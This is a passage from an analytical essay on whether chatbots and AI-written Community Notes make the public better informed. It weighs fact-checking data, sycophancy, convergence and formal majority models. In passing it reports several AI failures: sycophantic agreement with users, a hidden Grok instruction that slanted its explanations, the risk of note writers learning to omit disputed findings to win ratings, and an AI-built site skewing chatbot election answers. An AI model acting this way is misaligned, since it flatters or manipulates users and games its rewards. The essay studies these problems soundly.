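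An example shows what he might mean, and a further problem. Suppose a town uses Polis to discuss vaccines, and Polis finds two opinion groups. Over 90% of each group agree with "Doctors should take parents' worries seriously" and with "The clinic should open on Saturdays". "Vaccines don't cause autism" gets 98% agreement in one group and 25% in the other. The first two comments become the town's consensus, although together they don't form a position on anything. The consensus leaves out the most important finding because people dispute it. Agreement among participants, unlike agreement among experts, shows only what they are willing to accept.

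Connor relies mostly on media coverage and the developers' public statements, and de la Rive Box's was the only public criticism of this kind she found. Her argument leaves Polis a useful role. A map of where opinions already overlap can help a group decide what to discuss, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation scheme, has inspired attempts to set agendas this way. The map becomes misleading when officials present the overlap as the outcome of a debate that never took place.

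### Grok as referee

People tag Grok in spontaneous arguments. A few just want help with an insult. Bobek and colleagues give "Define woke for this idiot" as an example, though they classed only 0.4% of requests as harassment. Most users want information, so accuracy matters more here than in the experiments on gun laws.

*@Grok Is This True?* provides the best comparison with professionals. Wack and Warren (2026) summarise its latest results in their paper *Fact-check?*. On 188 posts, Grok's verdict matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the professionals matched one another 59.3% of the time. This suggests that Grok did about as well as another professional would have done on posts that were hard to judge. The percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody can be sure which fact-checker was right when they disagreed.

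Grok does worse when reliable information is scarce. In June 2025, the war between Israel and Iran led to many misleading posts, including AI-generated footage of strikes that never happened, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). People asked Grok what was real, and Chopra (2025) reported in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* that some of its answers were inaccurate or contradicted one another.

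Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. As a check, they ran a sample through Perplexity's model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, though two language models may make the same mistakes. If these verdicts are roughly right, people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Fact-checkers have concentrated on debunking, but someone who refuses to believe a sound vaccine study is also mistaken, and a chatbot can correct them by confirming that the study is sound.

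Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. This is a serious weakness when people use Grok to settle disputes, because a sceptic who distrusts it has no source to check for most of its answers.

Distrust of Grok also follows party lines. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment in which reading chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when people knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's, while there was no such difference for Perplexity's. So a correct answer from Grok could raise accuracy on average and still reduce agreement, if only one side accepts it.

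### Notes that both sides accept

X has another fact-checking system, Community Notes, which treats agreement across political lines as a sign of quality. Volunteers write short notes with sources to go under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The software then fits a model to all the ratings, which in simplified form is

rating = μ + a + h + p × q,

where μ is the average rating, a is how generous the rater is, h is how helpful the note is, p is the rater's political leaning and q is the note's slant. If only right-leaning raters like a note, the p × q term accounts for their ratings and h stays low. X displays a note only if h passes a threshold, so it needs support from people who usually disagree.

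This makes it hard for either side to use notes to attack the other, but few notes are displayed. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, all of which someone had asked Grok about, 3.3% displayed a note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that displayed one. Volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X's rules do not allow such notes to be displayed. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok usually replies before a helpful note appears, and that whether users ask Grok about a post doesn't predict whether the post will get one. They see the two systems as complements. Nobody checks Grok's fast answers, whereas a note appears more slowly, after it has passed a test.

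Language models can speed up the writing of Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models write notes while only people rate them, and X has since opened note-writing to AI. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people.

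Raters liked the AI's notes better than human ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI's notes scored about 10 points higher with politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher with right-leaning ones. Raters' comments suggest that they found the AI's language more neutral and its sources better. Its advantage was largest on topics such as health, where good sources are easy to find. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes again did slightly better.

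AI writers have since become a large part of the system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that they increased the number of notes shown by 86%, mostly by adding notes to posts for which no human had proposed one.

None of these figures measures accuracy. A note that people on both sides find helpful is probably more accurate than one that only one side likes, since each side has a motive to catch the other's errors. But a correct note saying that vaccines don't cause autism may never appear if enough people on one side refuse to rate it helpful. Developers have also begun training AI writers on the ratings. This rewards whatever both sides will accept, so an AI could learn to leave out findings that one side dislikes. X could guard against this by having specialists check a random sample of notes, including some that raters rejected,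 and publishing how often the ratings conflict with the evidence.

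## Whether better individual beliefs make a better-informed public

Suppose the elder sister and thousands of people like her accept a chatbot's accurate answer about vaccine deaths. The public then has fewer errors about vaccine deaths. According to Premise 5, such changes also make the public better at correcting its errors. But the chatbot may share the next error, and then somebody has to notice it, tell other people and get an answer from them. People who were right only because a chatbot told them may struggle to do that.

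### Four conditions for criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino worked out what correcting errors requires in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). In her view, science owes its objectivity less to the open-mindedness of individual scientists than to the criticism they get from one another. Criticism does its job only if a community meets four conditions:

- It has recognised forums for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
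- It responds to criticism, so that beliefs change over time when critics make good points.
- Its members share some standards, so that a critic can appeal to something her opponents also accept.
- It has "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Everyone who can contribute gets a hearing, and no view wins because of money or political power, although people can earn more authority through their work.

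The discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers more or less met all four. Marshall and Warren were little-known doctors in Perth, but *The Lancet* published their claim. Most other doctors disbelieved it, but both sides accepted clinical trials as a test, and doctors changed their minds when antibiotics cured patients. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics.

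Longino was writing about scientists, and a whole public will never meet her conditions as well as stomach specialists do. But her conditions make "collective truth-seeking" definite enough to test, since a public is better at it the more closely it meets them.

### What chatbots do to each condition

Forums probably suffer most. If the elder sister asks the family group chat about the neighbour who died after his second dose, a cousin with the same doubt can read the answers, and another cousin who is a nurse can object to a bad one. If she asks a chatbot, nobody else sees the question. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh fears that AI will turn public opinion into "a collection of private opinions" (quoted in Ahn's 2025 review of his book). He has in mind algorithms that tailor content to isolated users, but a private chat fits the description even better than a news feed, where strangers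 can comment under a post.

Some experimental evidence comes from a milder case. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two experiments on simulated social networks in which some users saw an AI-written summary. These users wrote better comments than the others, but they engaged less with the threads and their comments resembled the summary more closely. Better comments are a gain, but if comments follow the summary, fewer are likely to raise an objection it left out.

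Chatbots also respond weakly to criticism, because a chatbot that concedes a mistake to one user will usually repeat it to the next unless the developer intervenes. On Wikipedia, a reader who fixes an error fixes it for everyone, and the page's history shows who changed what. Developers could come closer to this by publishing the corrections users send them and what they did about each.

Chatbots might help people share standards. Most of the systems in Timoneda's audit gave climate sceptics and believers the same verdict. If the sisters hear the same account of what a large vaccine study can rule out, they have a shared starting point for argument, even if they still disagree about mandates. But people can only share a standard if they can see it. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a test of a feature on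 X that lets users ask Grok to explain a post. Grok's explanations were more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one by one and traced the imbalance to a single line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Readers could not have learned from an explanation that this line existed.

Chatbots make access to answers more equal, because anyone can question one at any hour, whatever their qualifications. Few people get that much attention from a climate scientist. But answering people's questions doesn't bring what they know to anyone else's attention. What the elder sister knows about her neighbour goes no further than her chat. Anyone in the United States can file a report with the government's vaccine safety system, where researchers may look at it, and a good chatbot would mention this.

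### The case that chatbots bring beliefs together

Other writers are more hopeful, mainly because they compare chatbots with social media rather than with a scientific community. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which push people's beliefs apart by giving them more varied accounts of the world, from converging media, which give them similar accounts. The printing press was a diverging medium because it let Protestants spread their ideas across Europe and let scholars compare contradictory texts. American network television was a converging medium. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts. Social media are another diverging medium, since each user gets a different feed.

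Matthews thinks chatbots are converging, because developers train them on similar text and they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context. After an immigration agent shot a woman dead in her car in Minneapolis, users on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok's answer was that she had not, which annoyed many readers, and Matthews reports that rival models gave similar answers.

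Dan Williams makes the stronger claim that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after social media took it away from experts (quoted by Roper in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Chatbots can answer a person's particular doubt without tiring, and without the condescension that puts people off human experts. Their makers want to sell expertise, so they have commercial and legal reasons to avoid misinformation. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that the most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams sees chatbots as an unexpected version of the expert bodies that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. Those bodies would assemble the facts for citizens who could never check them first-hand.

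The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains how this might work in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*. Training favours answers that are common and consistent in the text a chatbot learns from, and post-training narrows the range further. A chatbot then gives a vaccine sceptic a single answer, whereas a search engine gives him a list of results from which he can pick the one he likes.

These writers don't all expect chatbots to move people toward the same views. Williams expects convergence on what experts think. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, expects something closer to the country's average opinion, because the training text comes from both Democrats and Republicans. Hausfather notes that a model's consensus "isn't a vote of experts" but whatever its training made most likely. On vaccines and autism, only 55% of Americans in the Annenberg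 poll sided with the pediatricians, so a chatbot that reflected average opinion would give a much less definite answer than one that followed the research. The audits suggest that most current chatbots follow the research on settled questions, but this is a result of how developers have trained them so far, and nothing about language models guarantees it.

### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to measure the effect by having language models play users and discuss political subjects with several chatbots. In a column of 28 March 2026, discussed in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he argued that social media are populist and polarising and that AI may be the opposite. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes his findings that Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, that GPT, Gemini and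 DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left, and that all four moved them away from the extremes. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, although people who post on social media hold such beliefs disproportionately often.

How far the users moved was an assumption. According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch calculated each one's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's opinion.

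Suppose the sisters are 20% and 95% confident that vaccines don't cause autism, and a chatbot tells both of them 98%. Their confidence becomes 35.6% and 95.6%, and the gap between them shrinks from 75 points to 60. If the chatbot is badly wrong and tells both of them 5%, they end at 17% and 77%, and the gap again shrinks to 60. More generally, if two people hold opinions u₁ and u₂ and hear answers c₁ and c₂, the gap afterwards is

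0.8(u₁ − u₂) + 0.2(c₁ − c₂).

The gap between two people's views must therefore shrink unless the chatbot's answers to them are at least as far apart as their views were initially. Most of the convergence follows from the formula, whether the answers are true or false.

The 20% figure has little support either. Burn-Murdoch cited a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, but UnHerd objects that the study's chatbots were told to persuade people, and that its results don't justify a general 20% shift towards whatever a chatbot says. UnHerd also doubts that a language model playing a user responds to persuasion as a person would. Models tend to be agreeable, so simulated users may be persuaded too easily.

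The blog From Arse to Elbow also questions the opinion data. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the survey questions emphasised the differences between the parties, and that the "far left" position was more or less Barack Obama's. If so, some of the apparent nudges away from the fringe were away from an ordinary Democratic view.

The remaining evidence is about where the chatbots' answers lie, and on settled science it agrees with the audits of real products. The column provides no evidence about how much people's beliefs converge.

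### Flattery and rival chatbots

Sycophancy is the obvious threat to convergence. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave opinionated messages to five chatbots and found that all of them tended to agree with the opinions. Sycophancy is also Matthews's main doubt. He guesses that serious cases involve a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the fear of lawsuits will push companies to fix them, but he admits that he doesn't know.

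In the formula above, a chatbot that repeated each sister's opinion to her would leave the gap at 75. To widen the gap, it would have to take a more extreme position than the user. But the formula includes only people's positions, not how firmly they hold them, so it makes sycophancy look less harmful than it is. If a chatbot tells the elder sister that her doubts are well founded, she may become much harder to persuade next time without becoming more extreme.

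Chatbots could also divide people. The bad outcome, for Hausfather, is that people seek out models trained to reinforce their views, as they already do with television channels. He expects most people and companies to stay with the mainstream models and a motivated minority to use slanted ones. He also sees some hope in the MechaHitler episode, because few large companies would want to buy a chatbot that behaved that way after its owner adjusted its politics.

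That argument is stronger for businesses than for individuals. A bank loses money if its chatbot is wrong about interest rates. A man who enjoys hearing that climate science is a scam loses nothing noticeable if his chatbot is wrong about the climate, and a company could support itself by serving people like him. The two sides could stay divided even if their chatbots used similar models. If each side believes the other's chatbot is biased, getting the same correct answer from both will do little to bring them together.

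### Convergence on a mistake

Network television shows what can go wrong when people's views do converge. The three networks relied heavily on official sources and treated opinions outside a narrow range as suspect. Matthews calls the result convergence on "an inherently limited and slanted consensus". In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Within a few years the mood of the country and of the networks had changed, so a journalist could say the same things on air without trouble, though viewers had presumably been in broad agreement with one another both before and after the change.

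A simplified public shows how a shared source can do harm even if it is accurate. Suppose 101 people each judge whether a claim is true, and the public's view is whatever the majority thinks. If each person is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The Marquis de Condorcet published the idea in 1785. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because 101 people rarely make so many separate mistakes in the same direction.

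Now suppose there is a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and some people simply adopt its answer.

| | Majority right, if people alone are right 60% of the time | Majority right, if people alone are right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies the chatbot | 98% | 16% |
| 20 people copy it | 93% | 82% |
| Everyone copies it | 90% | 90% |

In the first column, copying makes individuals more accurate on average but the majority less accurate. With 20 people copying, the average person is right 66% of the time instead of 60%. When the chatbot is right, the majority is almost certainly right too. When it is wrong, all 20 copiers are wrong, so 51 of the other 81 people have to be right for the majority to be right. That happens about a third of the time, so the majority is right in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 93%, of cases.

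The second column is meant to represent questions that politics has distorted so badly that each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding more independent people then makes the majority more reliably wrong, so anything that breaks this pattern helps. If just 20 people copy the chatbot, the majority goes from usually wrong to usually right. The people misled by politics, who are the concern of this argument, would therefore gain most from an accurate shared source.

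Real publics break nearly all of the assumptions. People are not equally well informed, they don't decide what is true by a vote, and hardly anyone copies a chatbot outright. The assumption of independence matters most. If the 101 people took their views from three television channels, each independently right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only 65% of the time, and copying the chatbot would be a clear improvement. Nobody knows how independent people's judgements about climate or vaccines are, but the 98% figure is surely far too high, because so many people get their views from friends, parties and a few news outlets.

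### Five chatbots or one

Several chatbots would help if they made different mistakes. If the 101 people split about equally among five chatbots, each right 90% of the time independently of the rest, the majority would be right 99% of the time. If all five made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 90% of the time, the same as with one chatbot.

The evidence suggests that different chatbots make the same mistakes. The Oxford researchers asked models from different developers to turn people's writing on contested topics into better social media posts. Even when told to keep the original meaning, the models shifted the posts, mostly in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against the death penalty. These slants concern values, so they aren't errors in the sense of the example, but models that share them may well also share blind spots about facts. Noah Smith cites a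 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who found that different models wrote strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. He counts this in chatbots' favour because he thinks the country would benefit from more consensus, though he admits in a footnote that everyone can share a false belief.

Search can give chatbots a source in common as well. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes tests that *The Washington Post* ran before the US elections of November 2026 to see how chatbots answered questions about them. ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides, but in a second round of tests it also linked often to the Ballot Brief. One man runs the site, which he built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. Someone who checked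 Copilot's answer against Claude's might have taken them for independent sources when both relied on the same site.

### Dead dogma

The majority example also leaves out that a public can correct its mistakes over time, as long as somebody still objects to them. If 101 people judge for themselves and the majority is wrong, up to 50 of them are right and can argue with the rest. But if they all copy a chatbot's wrong answer, none of them has a reason to object.

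John Stuart Mill thought that a public needs objectors even when it is right. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that silencing an opinion is a mistake whether the opinion is true, partly true or wholly false. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it will come to hold their own view as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", forgetting the reasons for it and eventually what it means.

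The younger sister's belief about vaccine deaths is in some danger of this. She is right, but if her uncle asks how anyone could know, she has to ask the chatbot again. People who don't know why a belief is true are presumably easier to talk out of it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 became less accurate after questioning a single chatbot that was wrong half the time.

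Chatbots could also be a remedy. Mill expected people to agree on more and more as knowledge advanced, and he thought this was mostly good. But he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates did by questioning people until they discovered how little they understood. A chatbot could question the younger sister this way whenever she liked. This would have only partly satisfied Mill, who also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them. She would also have to ask to be questioned, and someone who wants four paragraphs to paste into a group chat is not looking for that.

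Mill's argument also has limits. Parents who vaccinate their children without being able to defend the Danish studies still protect them, and a public that reopened every settled question would have no time for the open ones. For those purposes, it is enough that some people know the reasons and others can find them. This becomes dangerous if specialists, journalists and sceptics start relying on the same chatbots as everyone else, because they would have to notice any mistakes.

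### Private control over belief

Longino's fourth condition rules out views that prevail through money or power, and a few companies own the chatbots that most people use. A paper on "epistemic domination" written by Claude Opus 4.6 argues against this arrangement. Mounk, a political theorist by training, had Claude write it to find out whether AI could produce publishable work in his field, and he published it in *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*. He thought it could, but he did not adopt the paper's thesis as his own.

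The paper defines epistemic domination as an actor's arbitrary capacity to shape the conditions under which a political community reasons and judges. A company can have this capacity without misusing it. Even if a developer's chatbot is scrupulously accurate about vaccines, people who rely on it still depend on the developer continuing to want that, and they have no say in the matter. The paper draws on Mill and on Alexis de Tocqueville, who feared in the 1830s that citizens of a democracy, having no aristocrats to defer to, would defer to public opinion.

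Facebook and Google chose which articles people saw, but a chatbot writes the answer itself. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that this gives readers less chance of noticing what somebody left out. Roper gives an example from search, where Google has begun testing its own headlines on other publishers' stories.

Some owners of newspapers and television networks interfered with coverage too, but a reader could at least compare her paper with her neighbour's. It is much harder to compare millions of private chatbot conversations, or to tell that the answers have changed. People noticed when Musk interfered clumsily with Grok, but they might miss an owner who shifted the answers slightly every month. Regular outside audits with published results would restore some of the public's ability to check, although they would not give anyone else a say in what the owner does next.

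### Publics that organise

Nearly all these arguments, whether optimistic or pessimistic, treat the public as a collection of individuals with opinions. Some political scientists think this leaves out most of what makes democracy work. They follow the philosopher John Dewey, who held that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and organise to do something about it. People mostly form their political views in groups such as churches, unions and parties. These groups bargain over their interests, and because they will have to deal with one another again, they have a reason to compromise and to accept defeat. On this view, impartial deliberation among randomly chosen citizens and the software that supports it are useful but secondary.

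In the United States, a formula decides who gets a donated kidney, and so in some cases who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument over a new formula at first, but patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of what was fair, forced their way into it. It took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. A chatbot could have explained the survival statistics to any patient in an afternoon, but it could not have given her a place in the discussions or made the doctors answer her.

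What public bodies do with scientific facts depends a great deal on who is organised, even though the facts themselves, such as how many years a kidney lasts, do not. The CDC rewrote its page on autism and vaccines after a veteran of the anti-vaccine movement became health secretary. The most effective opposition came from organised pediatricians and a senator with a vote to bargain with, and Americans who individually believed the pediatricians contributed very little to it. If chatbots raised the share of Americans who believe the pediatricians from 55% to 65%, the increase would matter mainly to the extent that some of the extra people joined a group, wrote to an official or voted differently.

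AI could strengthen or weaken organised groups. A group divided over school vaccination could use a tool like the Habermas Machine to find what its members agree on. Campaigns can also use AI to send each supporter a personalised message, which may win an election but leaves supporters with little in common afterwards. There is hardly any research on either effect.

### Looking for an effect in the population

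Perhaps none of this will matter much. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's habits than to transform how they understand politics. It predicts that most people will still follow little political news, and that large, lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. It predicts larger effects elsewhere, such as in what governments can do when they control AI development and build their preferred narratives into it.

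Some arithmetic supports the paper's scepticism. Suppose that over a year one adult in twenty discusses a false belief with an accurate chatbot, and each becomes 12 points less confident in it, as in the debunking trials. Average confidence across all adults would then fall by 0.6 points. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, two polls of 2,500 people could not reliably distinguish that fall from no change. The effect would also have to last, and in the climate trials most of it faded.

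Small effects can accumulate, though. The Oxford researchers simulated social networks using data from X and Facebook, and found that slight biases in AI-edited posts could gradually shift opinion across a community. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people influence one another, and Burn-Murdoch's 20% figure has the same weakness.

No study has yet measured how chatbots have affected a whole population's beliefs. The figures Kotran cites for the convergence thesis measure use, such as OpenAI's report of more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The closest data on beliefs are discouraging, as the share of Americans who firmly reject the claim about vaccine deaths fell in the three years to May 2026, while chatbot use was growing quickly. This is not evidence that chatbots caused the fall, since an opponent of vaccines took charge of US health policy in the same period.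 But whatever good the chatbots did was not enough to outweigh other influences. Williams himself told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that there is "enormous uncertainty at almost every level" about how AI will affect society.

A better test would choose some towns at random, give people there free access to a chatbot that audits had found accurate, and track beliefs in those towns and in others for several years. It should also record how quickly people in each town drop a claim after scientists retract it, and whether anyone there spots a mistake by the chatbot.
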